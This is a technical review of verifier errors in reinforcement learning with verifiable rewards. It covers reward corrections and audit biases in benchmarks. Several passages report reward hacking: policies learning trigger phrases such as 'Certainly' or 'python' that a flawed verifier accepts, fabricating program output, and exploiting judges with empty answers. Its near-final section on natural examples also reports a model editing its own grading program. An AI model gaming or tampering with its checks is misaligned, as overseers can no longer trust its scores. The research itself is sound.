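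At J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. The start of training explains this better than late training does. With a 70% false positive rate, most answers pass, so a reward is weak evidence that an answer is right. With a 70% false negative rate and no false positives, few answers pass, but all of them are right and each gets a large advantage. If every answer has a 12.8% chance of being right, the average advantage of a right answer over a wrong one in groups of eight is about 0.60 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. Rad and colleagues connect the result to their formulas for late training, but those formulas seem to imply the opposite, because under them wrong answers disappear faster when there are no false negatives.

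### Random errors

In other experiments, training also tolerated a good deal of random error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks, and reversed all the test results for a random share of the groups. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score late in training was within one point of the score without errors, but at 20% the 95% interval included a loss of 2.9 points.

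Reversing every verdict in a group changes the sign of every advantage. If this happens to 20% of groups, the average update keeps its direction but shrinks to 60% of its size. Errors in individual verdicts seem more harmful. Reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing the verdicts in 10% of whole groups lowered it to 0.891, although the result for individual verdicts comes from only two runs.

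Some models tolerate much less error than the theory predicts. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower training.

Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up in training, which they note doesn't represent a verifier with persistent blind spots. They also tried replacing the tests with a language model that predicted the test results. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, each in a single run.

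### Errors with a pattern

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random errors from systematic ones in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. It is systematic if its probability also depends on the question or on a feature of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. A policy can learn to produce or avoid such a feature, which changes the verifier's error rates.

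Suppose a verifier is perfect except that it accepts every answer beginning with "Certainly". Suppose also that the policy is right 5% of the time, and that 5% of its right answers and 5% of its wrong ones begin with that word. The false positive rate is then 5% and J is 0.95. But answers beginning with "Certainly" always earn a reward, while others earn one only 5% of the time, so training makes the word more common. Once every answer begins with it, the verifier accepts everything and J is zero. Every answer then gets the same reward, so all advantages are zero and learning stops at whatever accuracy the policy has reached.

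Egashira and colleagues tested such rules on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can check exactly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with new problems at every step, and added one kind of error at a time to the exact checker. The table shows the share of 500 new sums that each model got right on one attempt.

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
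|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

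Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. The policy could avoid the false negatives just by no longer using the bracket. When the verifier accepted near misses, almost every answer earned a reward by about step 50, and accuracy plateaued well below its usual level. With the "python" rule, accuracy collapsed. Repeated runs and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo showed the same pattern.

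The two words had different effects because the policy answered differently with each. It put "Certainly" at the start and then did the arithmetic mostly correctly, but with "python" it wrote something that looked like a program and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the average advantage that answers containing a phrase would have under the exact checker. They trained OLMo with 51 short phrases as the trigger. Common phrases with a negative advantage led to collapse. With "reason step by", for example, the policy learned to repeat its instructions without answering. Phrases with a positive advantage usually led to a plateau. "Let me verify" had a negative advantage but appeared in only 5.9% of answers at the start, and accuracy still reached 89%, presumably because the policy learned to do the arithmetic before the phrase became common.

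The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how training turned out. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, so that it accepted them only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This lowered the initial false positive rate but led to worse results, probably because it taught the policy to guess consistently in one direction. Errors also did less harm when they were inconsistent. When the verifier applied the "python" rule only 80% of the time, accuracy no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the policy no longer exploited the word.

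For verifier errors that caused plateaus, using the exact checker once every ten steps brought accuracy close to normal after a delay. Under the "python" rule, training still collapsed at that rate and recovered only when the exact checker was used every other step. Even then, the false positive rate usually rose to 100%, because the policy learned to include the trigger as well as solve the problem. The flawed verifier then accepted everything, so the policy could learn only from the steps that used the exact checker.

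These are simple sums with errors that the researchers designed, and a real verifier probably has several faults at once. But *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) provides similar evidence from the updates themselves. It compares the updates that flawed rewards would produce on mathematics problems with those from true rewards, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions. Flipping a random 20% of rewards left the cosine at about 1. It fell to 0.29 when the same share was flipped by a rule that rejected the longest right answers and accepted the shortest wrong ones. When the rule flipped 31%, the cosine was −0.13, so the average update pointed away from the true one. J was still about 0.37 at that rate, if the rule affected right and wrong answers equally often.

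### Training on a weak test suite

Real test suites make systematic errors, because the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* measured how such errors affect training, in an experiment whose main hypotheses and margins were fixed in advance. It trained the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks. The reward came from the original tests in one arm, about three per task, and from about 105 automatically generated tests per task in the other. Each arm had five runs of 400 steps, with the same tasks and settings.

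The arm with the original tests received 8.37 points more reward during training. On 292 held-out tasks scored with the larger suites, it finished 0.20 points behind, with a 90% interval from 0.74 points behind to 0.42 ahead. That whole interval is within the study's preset limit for an acceptable loss, which was less than 1.5 points. The weak tests exaggerated the model's progress but did not measurably reduce what it learned.

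Some of the apparent exaggeration came from faults in the larger suite. The study examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward from the original tests but failed the additional ones, and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. The interval around that figure is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the errors clustered in certain tasks. Most of the other programs failed for different reasons, such as tests that rejected correct code, inputs that the task didn't allow, or time limits. Counting all 2,821 as wrong would have roughly doubled the number of wrong programs.

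The rewards for wrong programs were easy to predict. The study generated 16 programs per task with the model before training and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. Tasks with such programs accounted for most of the false positives during training. On those tasks, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

Training did not make the false positives more common. They made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The models already wrote most of the same kinds of wrong program before training. Runs of 800 steps with two other models showed no growth either, although the test for one of these models could easily have missed a moderate increase.

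This outcome is much better than the one with "python", even though both verifiers made the same mistakes repeatedly. The likely reason is that a wrong program that passes one task's tests usually gets no reward on another, so the policy had no general habit to learn. Wilson and colleagues' calculations support this explanation, since errors with no common direction largely cancel when an update combines many problems.

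The study covers only small models, short tasks and fairly brief training. It also couldn't reliably detect losses between 0.2 and 1.5 points. In an exploratory analysis, the arm with the original tests did 1.6 points worse on held-out tasks with weak tests, but a second model showed a similar-sized difference in the opposite direction. A more capable model might find a trick that works on many test suites.

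### Rewards from the policy's own majority vote

Rewards based on the policy's own majority vote can be more accurate than the majority answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which only 37% of majority answers were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were, because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong majority and so correctly earned no reward. Wilson and colleagues found that the average update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the one from true answers in all five models they tested, but training on majority votes improved accuracy less. After 20 training steps, one model's majority-answer accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority votes and to 84.5% with true answers.

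Longer training often ends in collapse, as in the CARE experiments when no true labels were available. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found that rewards based on a model's own votes or confidence consistently raised performance and then lowered it, though training on small sets of problems could avoid the collapse. According to Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, the collapse appears only when training uses many problems, and it often continues until the policy gives every problem the same answer, so that the vote is unanimous and every answer earns the full reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that only models specialized in mathematics were even partly robust.

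### Error rates that change during training

The main difference from medicine is that a model can learn to produce false positives. Each RLVR update makes the answers that the verifier accepted more likely, including any it accepted wrongly, whereas one patient's exercise test doesn't make the next patient more likely to test positive. Error rates measured before training may therefore change during it.

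A verifier's error rates depend on how the policy writes its answers, even before training starts. Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, tested an exact-match verifier on a fixed set of constructed answers and found an error rate of about 71% in English, Japanese and Chinese. On school mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B had solved correctly, the verifier rejected 64.2% of the Japanese answers, 12.2% of the English ones and 7.3% of the Chinese ones. The model tended to put its Japanese answers in angle brackets, which accounted for 307 of the 308 Japanese rejections. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the verifier's error rate was highest in English. Results on the fixed set would not have predicted either model's error rates.

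Better policies can also make mistakes that are harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier with no answer key whose specificity fell from 68% to 17% as it checked stronger models. This comparison used different models, not one model at different stages of training. For verifiers with an answer key, they call such a decline a hypothesis.

The clearest natural examples involve judges. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer. In another, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the policy learned within about 170 steps that the judge accepted empty answers. A policy that can edit the program that grades it can raise its reward more directly. Phi-4-mini learned to do this in 99.9% of its attempts, and its rate of correct solutions fell to 1.2%. In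 a similar experiment, however, only two of eight models learned to tamper with the tests without having seen examples.

A model's adaptation can also reduce a verifier's errors. Egashira and colleagues tried a verifier that rejected every right answer written in English. Its false negative rate was almost 100% at first, so its J was close to zero. Qwen began answering in Chinese, the false negative rate fell quickly, and accuracy rose after a delay. The "python" verifier made few errors at first, but training with it destroyed the model's ability to do the sums. Comparing the two by their initial J would therefore have favored the worse verifier.

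## Correcting rewards for verifier errors

A developer who knows a verifier's error rates can try to remove their effect from the reward. Rogan and Gladen's formula corrects a pass rate by subtracting the false positive rate and dividing by J. The backward correction does the same to the reward for a single answer:

corrected reward = (observed reward − false positive rate) / J

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati et al., 2025) adapted this formula from research on training classifiers with noisy labels. Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, so that J is 0.6. An acceptance, normally worth 1, becomes 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. A rejection, normally worth 0, becomes −0.1/0.6, or about −0.17. On average, a right answer then gets 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17, or 1, and a wrong answer gets 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17, or 0, the same as with a perfect verifier.

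If this verifier accepts 40% of the policy's answers, the average corrected reward is 0.5, which is also the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the policy's accuracy. But the correction works only on average. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts now earns 1.5 instead of 1.

The corrected rewards also vary more as J shrinks, because the reward for an acceptance always exceeds the reward for a rejection by 1/J. With 40% false positives and 50% false negatives (J = 0.1), the reward is +6 for an acceptance and −4 for a rejection. Right answers still average 1 and wrong ones 0, but individual rewards have a standard deviation of about 5. The variance for a right answer is 25, compared with 0.58 in the first example, so it takes about 43 times as many answers to average out the noise to the same degree.

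### How normalization cancels the correction

When a verifier accepts two of eight answers, GRPO gives the accepted ones an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. With the corrected rewards of 1.5 and −0.17, the group's average is 0.25 and its standard deviation is 0.72, so the advantages are 1.25/0.72 and −0.42/0.72, which are again +1.73 and −0.58. Because GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, it cancels any correction that only adds a constant to the rewards or multiplies them by a positive one.

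Gupta and Joshi conclude that the published corrections come after normalization, but El Mansouri and colleagues correct the rewards first and then change the divisor. They estimate the standard deviation of the true rewards from the variance of the corrected rewards minus the variance that verifier errors add. This difference can be negative in a small group, in which case they use a small positive number instead.

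El Mansouri and colleagues also apply the correction to Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Without that division, the correction doesn't cancel out, but it has very little effect. They prove that random errors shrink the average Dr. GRPO update to J times its error-free size without changing its direction. They use one pair of error rates for all problems, so their correction multiplies every advantage by the same 1/J. With a J of 0.59, this is equivalent to taking steps 1.7 times as large and reducing the KL penalty to 59% of its usual weight. A developer could make both changes without a formula for verifier errors, although J indicates how large they should be.

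To estimate the error rates, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training problems. They left half of the reference answers unchanged and corrupted the other half by changing numbers in mathematics answers and adding bugs to programs. They then counted how often a reward model misjudged each group. The table shows their results with Dr. GRPO on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and APPS (programming tasks).

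| Task, policy and reward model | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B, Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 21.6% | 32.4% | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B, AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 21.6% | 32.4% | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B, AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 52.5% | 59.2% |
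| APPS, Qwen3-0.6B, RM-Mistral-7B | 53.0% | 23.3% | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| APPS, Llama-3.2-1B, RM-Mistral-7B | 53.0% | 23.3% | 8.6% | 8.7% |

The correction also raised accuracy in all 16 Dr. GRPO comparisons in which the researchers flipped correct rewards at known rates, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gains. But in three of them Llama-3.2-1B did better with corrected rewards than with error-free ones, by 2.8 to 5.4 points. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularization. The original step size and penalty may also have been poor choices for this model, or results may vary a lot between runs.

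Their experiments with ordinary GRPO give some idea of that variation. With the Llama reward model, accuracy was 76.5% without a correction, 72.8% with corrected rewards and the usual divisor, and 79.1% with corrected rewards and the new divisor. El Mansouri and colleagues take the drop to 72.8% as confirmation that correcting the rewards alone is harmful. But by their own algebra, the usual divisor cancels the correction, so the first two runs had the same advantages for the same verdicts and should differ only by chance. The 3.7-point difference between those runs is larger than the full method's 2.7-point gain.

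The estimated error rates may also be wrong for the policy's own answers, which would be another example of the spectrum effect. A reward model may be better or worse at detecting an error made by changing one number in a reference solution than at detecting the policy's natural mistakes.

### A correction that needs only the false negative rate

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive a backward and a forward correction. The forward correction reweights each verdict in the update so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with a perfect verifier. It requires only the false negative rate.

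A simple set of weights shows how this is possible. If the false negative rate is 30%, each acceptance gets a weight of +0.3 and each rejection gets −0.7. Right answers then average 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7, which is zero whatever the false positive rate. Wrong answers average −0.6 if the false positive rate is 10% and −0.3 if it is 40%. Both equal −J. Training therefore moves the policy away from wrong answers as long as J is positive, and the unknown false positive rate affects only the speed. These weights also avoid dividing by J, so they can't grow very large, which probably helps explain why Cai and colleagues found the forward correction more stable when errors were frequent.

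If the false negative rate is zero, acceptances have a weight of 0 and rejections a weight of −1, so the policy learns only from its rejected answers. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues for trusting rejections more than acceptances when a verifier errs mainly by accepting wrong answers. When a language model checked its own answers to olympiad problems, almost all its rejections were right, but it rejected only 9 to 13% of the wrong answers. Public tests for programming tasks rejected 82 to 91% of wrong programs.

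Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training with what they call an appeals mechanism. According to Gupta and Joshi, the mechanism sends about 10% of the rule-based checker's rejections to a small language model for a second check. This is partial verification, with the checker's verdict as the index test. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,000 answers and rejects 600. The language model rechecks a random 60 of the rejected answers and finds that 12 were correct, which implies about 120 correct answers among the 600. If all 400 accepted answers were correct, the false negative rate is 120/520, or 23%.

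The estimate assumes that the rule accepts no wrong answers, which is nearly true for many mathematics checkers. It also assumes that the second verifier is always right. If its sensitivity were 80% and its specificity 70%, it would accept about 24 of the 60 answers instead of 12, and the estimated false negative rate would be 37.5%.

Gupta and Joshi report that when false negatives depended on the format of an answer, the forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. Uncorrected errors could also damage abilities outside mathematics. In one case, Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9. With real verifiers, the corrections gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. Small gains are unsurprising when the rule is already good, because a J of 0.9 leaves little to correct.

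### Rechecking every rejection

The second verifier can also change the rewards directly. Xu and colleagues did this with TinyV, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecked the rule's rejections in their experiment on hard-to-check problems. They rewarded a rejected answer if TinyV accepted it.

The motivation was the audit in which 38.5% of the answers the rule rejected turned out to be right. Xu and colleagues counted an answer as right only if two larger language models both said so. They then checked 200 of the answers counted as right by hand and found one mistake. That check supports 38.5% as a minimum, but it doesn't measure how many other right answers the two models missed.

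TinyV added about 6% to the cost of training. The table shows how many percentage points it added to each policy's accuracy, compared with training on the rule's verdicts alone.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | +10.0 | +6.4 |
| MATH | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| AMC | −1.2 | +4.8 |
| Olympiad | +0.8 | −1.0 |
| Average | +2.6 | +2.8 |

Without HardVerify-Math, the average gains are 0.2 and 1.6 points. The rule-based checker graded the other three benchmarks and may have rejected some right answers that the policy had learned to write in unusual formats. A language model graded HardVerify-Math and may have made some of the same mistakes as TinyV.

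More accurate verifiers have had similarly modest effects elsewhere. Gupta and Joshi cite xVerify, which classified answers far more accurately than a standard rule-based checker but improved training by only 0.8 points. Another combination of rules and a model gained 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%.

Gupta and Joshi also point out that Xu and colleagues don't report TinyV's own false positive rate. This matters because a second verifier that checks only rejected answers can add false positives but never remove any. Suppose a rule has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 99%, and the second verifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 70%. The rule accepts 85% of right answers and the second verifier accepts 80% of the remaining 15%, for a total of 97%. But the second verifier also accepts 30% of the wrong answers the rule rejected, which raises the false positive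 rate from 1% to 30.7%.

The table compares this with a test suite that has the opposite weakness, assuming in each case that the two verifiers err independently.

| Design | Sensitivity | False positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 85% | 1% | 0.84 |
| Rule, with rejections rechecked | 97% | 30.7% | 0.66 |
| Test suite alone | 99% | 30% | 0.69 |
| Test suite, with rejections rechecked | 99.8% | 51% | 0.49 |
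| Test suite, with acceptances rechecked | 79.2% | 9% | 0.70 |

The damage is greatest on hard problems. If the policy gets 10% of 1,000 answers right, the rule alone rewards 85 right answers and 9 wrong ones. The checker adds rewards for 12 more right answers and about 267 more wrong ones, so 74% of all rewards go to wrong answers.

For this rule, the checker would need a specificity of about 88% to leave J unchanged. The required specificity would be lower for a weaker rule. If the rule accepted only 50% of right answers, which is typical of the general-science results in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the same checker would raise J from 0.49 to 0.59. TinyV's training gains suggest that it is considerably better than this example checker, at least on the answers its policies generated.

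*Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a second verifier more cautiously. It applies an update directly when confidence in the first verdict is high and drops it when confidence is low. For intermediate confidence, it runs a second verifier, up to a fixed budget, and applies the update only if the two agree. The second verifier can therefore block a reward but can't grant one that the first verifier rejected.

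Hu and colleagues choose the confidence thresholds using a separate set of answers with known labels, to put a statistical limit on the share of applied updates that point the wrong way. With Qwen3.5-0.8B on GSM8K and a limit of 8%, the actual share was 7.0%, compared with about 9.6% if the same number of updates had been chosen at random. However, the system dropped almost 59% of updates. The guarantee also covers only the policy and verifier that supplied the calibration data, so Hu and colleagues require a new calibration when either changes.

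### Wrong answer keys

Both corrections assume that every right answer has the same chance of rejection and every wrong answer the same chance of acceptance. This assumption fails when a problem's answer key is wrong. The verifier then rejects every right answer to that problem and always accepts one particular wrong answer, which may be the one the policy already produces most often.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested this case with an existing data set whose answer keys were wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong keys were right, because the original key listed only one of several valid answers or a checker had missed an equivalent form. Earlier studies had used this data to argue that training tolerates completely wrong labels. Zhu and Kang removed the problems with right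 keys and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769.

With every answer key wrong, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct keys, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two groups of competition problems. With 10% of the keys wrong, accuracy was about 1.5 points lower on average. The policy received 149% more reward with the wrong keys than with the correct ones because the wrong keys matched answers it already tended to give.

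Zhu and Kang then made half of the keys wrong and tried five modified training methods, including the forward correction. They gave the correction the true error rates, but it still performed about the same as ordinary GRPO. All five methods finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct keys.

Knowing the average error rates doesn't help. For example, suppose half of the answer keys are wrong, and 40% of the policy's wrong answers on those problems match the key. On the other problems, the verifier makes no mistakes, so J is 1. On the problems with a wrong key, its sensitivity is zero and its false positive rate is 40%, so J is −0.4. If right and wrong answers are equally common in both halves, the averages are a false negative rate of 50%, a false positive rate of 20% and a J of 0.3. The forward weights are then +0.5 for an acceptance and −0.5 for a rejection on every problem. When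 the key is wrong, every right answer gets −0.5 and the wrong answer that matches the key gets +0.5. In the theory of Rad and colleagues, a negative J drives accuracy on such problems toward zero. To correct the rewards on these problems, a developer would need to know which keys are wrong, and could then simply replace them.

Zhu and Kang did this for BIRD, a data set for training models to turn questions into database queries. One researcher proposed corrections to 600 randomly chosen training examples, and another checked them. They found errors in 372 (62%). Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected examples than after training on the originals. Models trained on the original examples with the forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on the corrected examples, and one scored significantly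 lower than it did with ordinary GRPO.

These errors came from human annotators, so the failure is not limited to keys copied from a model's own mistakes. Correcting keys is slow, but it fixes the reward on the affected problems whatever caused the error. Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude that only re-verifying the labels worked for wrong references. They also note that neither correction has been tested against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger. If the verifier accepts anything beginning with "Certainly", scaling all the rewards by the same factor still leaves those answers with the highest reward.

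### What to report about a verifier

Gupta and Joshi recommend that studies report a verifier's false positive and false negative rates, or J with an interval, measured on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Rates from a fixed test set can be wrong even at the start, as the Japanese answers in angle brackets showed. A single measurement on the policy's outputs can go out of date as the policy changes. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the share of problems on which the rule had wrongly rejected at least one answer reached 46.7% for one model and 50.5% for another by the end of training.

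Estimating a verifier's sensitivity and false positive rate requires checking some accepted answers and some rejected ones. Suppose the verifier accepts 4,000 of the policy's 10,000 answers, and people check a random 200 acceptances and 200 rejections. They find 10 wrong answers among the acceptances and 20 right ones among the rejections, which scale up to 200 false positives and 600 false negatives. Sensitivity is then 3,800/4,400, or 86%, and the false positive rate is 200/5,600, or 3.6%. Sampling error in the number of wrongly rejected answers alone means the sensitivity could be anywhere from about 82% to 92%, so detecting a small change during training would take more checks.

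Studies should also report the verifier's exact version and settings. *Where the Verifier Fails* notes that studies almost never give the configuration, although two configurations of one software library disagreed on 49.9% of the rewritten answers in the paper's audit. It also recommends counting crashes separately from rejections, since a verifier that crashes on a wrong answer hasn't correctly identified it as wrong.

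Error rates alone can hide a pattern that a policy could exploit. The same audit found a verifier that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more. If few problems have such large answers, this fault barely changes the overall false positive rate. Gupta and Joshi therefore also recommend reporting whether errors are random or systematic, probing language-model verifiers with adversarial answers, and recording a trusted measure of correctness alongside the training reward.

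## Audits that recheck only failures or flagged outputs

Checking acceptances as well as rejections takes time, so auditors often recheck only the verdicts that look wrong. Medical researchers did the same in the 1990s and called it discrepant analysis.

When DNA tests for chlamydia were new, they seemed more sensitive than cell culture, the usual reference standard. If the DNA test found an infection that culture had missed, the result counted as a false positive. *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* (1998) describes the researchers' solution, which was to run a further test on specimens that were positive on the DNA test but negative on culture. If the further test was positive, they reclassified the patient as infected and recalculated the DNA test's accuracy.

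Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, objected that this makes sensitivity and specificity too high, even if the further test is perfect. *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), from the FDA, which regulates medical tests in the US, shows why with an example of 220 people, 51 of whom are ill.

| New test | Older test | People | Truly ill |
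|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 |

The two tests disagree on nine people, and a perfect third test agrees with the new test on eight of them. Discrepant analysis counts those eight as agreements and assumes that both tests are right about the 211 people on whom they already agreed. But among those 211, both tests miss six people who are ill and wrongly flag one who is not.

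| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| New test compared with the older test | 90.9% | 97.2% |
| After discrepant analysis | 97.8% | 100% |
| True values | 86.3% | 99.4% |

Rechecking only the disagreements can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. The FDA points out that even settling them by coin flip would improve the apparent agreement. In this example, coin flips would settle about half of the nine disagreements in the new test's favor and raise agreement from 95.9% to about 98%.

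Discrepant analysis doesn't always make an estimate worse. In the example, it moves sensitivity further from the true value but specificity closer to it. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, show that the resolved figures are always higher than the original ones, but that either may be closer to the true values. Which is closer depends partly on how often both tests make the same mistake, which can't be learned by rechecking only the disagreements.

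Some laboratories still use the method. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* retested only the specimens on which two respiratory tests disagreed, then used the majority of the three results as the standard for both. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also investigated disagreements but left the original accuracy figures unchanged, as the FDA recommends.

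### Correcting an answer key where one model failed

The same problem arises when auditors correct a benchmark's answer key. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 two-option questions, and the key is wrong for 100 of them. Models A and B each get 80% of the questions right, and their errors are independent of each other and of the errors in the key.

Each model scores 720 on the 900 questions with a correct key. On the 100 with a wrong key, each model gives 80 right answers, which are marked wrong, and 20 wrong answers, which are marked right. Both models therefore score 740 out of 1,000, or 74.0%.

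Now suppose auditors review only the 260 questions on which the key marked A wrong, and they correct the key on 80 of them. A gains 80 points and keeps the 20 it got by giving wrong answers that matched wrong keys. B gets 64 of the 80 corrected questions right, but it scores only 4 on the 20 whose keys are still wrong, because it usually gives the right answer and the key marks that wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
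|---|---|---|
| Original key | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| Key corrected where A was marked wrong | 82.0% | 78.8% |
| Key corrected everywhere | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The audit gives one of two equally good models a 3.2-point lead. Reviewing every question that either model failed would remove the lead, but both scores would still be slightly too high, at 80.4%, because auditors would miss the four wrong answer keys that both models happened to match.

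The inflation is usually smaller when questions have free-form answers. A wrong answer then rarely matches a wrong key by chance, so a model fails almost every question with a wrong key, and an audit of its failures finds almost all of those keys. The exception is a key that contains a mistake the model also tends to make.

OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified also concentrated on tasks that models often failed. The share of faulty tasks it found therefore applies only to those tasks, and the share in the whole benchmark could be much lower.

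### Regrading physics benchmarks

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) reported an expert audit of six physics benchmarks. Reviewers attributed each failure to the model, to a grader that had rejected a right answer, or to a faulty question or reference answer in the benchmark.

On four of the benchmarks, experts reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate run. The model had up to five attempts per question on HLE-Physics and PHYBench, but only one on PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics. On the other two benchmarks, experts reviewed questions regardless of how the model had answered, covering all 50 in CMT-Benchmark and 56 of the 70 in CritPt.

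The table gives GPT-5.6-Sol's average score over four attempts, except that CritPt's first score averages five attempts on all 70 questions.

| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 failures of 202 | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| PHYBench | 56 failures of 100 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
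| PRISM-Physics | 74 failures of 100 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 22 failures of 100 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| CMT-Benchmark | All 50 | 30 | Unknown | 2 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 21 | Unknown | 5 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

Benchmark or grader errors caused 238 of the 250 failures (95%) on the first four benchmarks. Ansari and colleagues removed the faulty questions from those four benchmarks and repaired faulty questions in the other two where they could.

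The design could inflate the corrected scores on the first four benchmarks, because a faulty question was removed only if GPT-5.6-Sol had failed it. The clearest case is HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general exam. The original score equals about 95.5 right answers out of 202. The same number out of the 116 remaining questions would be 82%, so removing failed questions is enough to explain the whole rise. Removing them is legitimate if they were faulty, but nobody checked the 104 questions that the model had passed for similar faults.

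Ansari and colleagues also report that GPT-5.6-Sol solved 91.4% of the remaining HLE-Physics questions at least once in four attempts. This figure is high almost by construction, because the grader or the reviewers had accepted an answer the model gave in the earlier run on 108 of the 116 questions.

Comparisons between models are even more vulnerable to this bias. On UGPhysics, GPT-5.6-Sol was 3.5 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro before the audit and 1.2 points ahead after it. A faulty question that caused only Gemini to fail would still be in the benchmark. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol went from last of three models to first, but most of its failures there were grader errors, and Ansari and colleagues regraded all three models with a new grader.

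An audit that rechecks only failures can miss many faults, as the CMT-Benchmark results show. Before the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol passed 36 of the 50 questions at least once in four attempts. Only 20 questions had no fault, so it must have passed at least 16 of the 30 faulty ones. An audit limited to the 14 questions it always failed would have found fewer than half of the faulty questions.

But a fault in a question doesn't necessarily make an accepted answer wrong. For example, one CritPt question did not specify which of two common spin conventions to use, and the two gave energies that differed by a factor of four. A model that happened to choose the intended convention would pass before and after the repair.

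The main finding, that most failures were not the model's fault, probably still stands because the reviewers examined every failure. Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 failures, and in 22 of these only one reviewer blamed the model. Even if the model was at fault in all 22, it was responsible for at most 34 of the 250 failures, or 14%.

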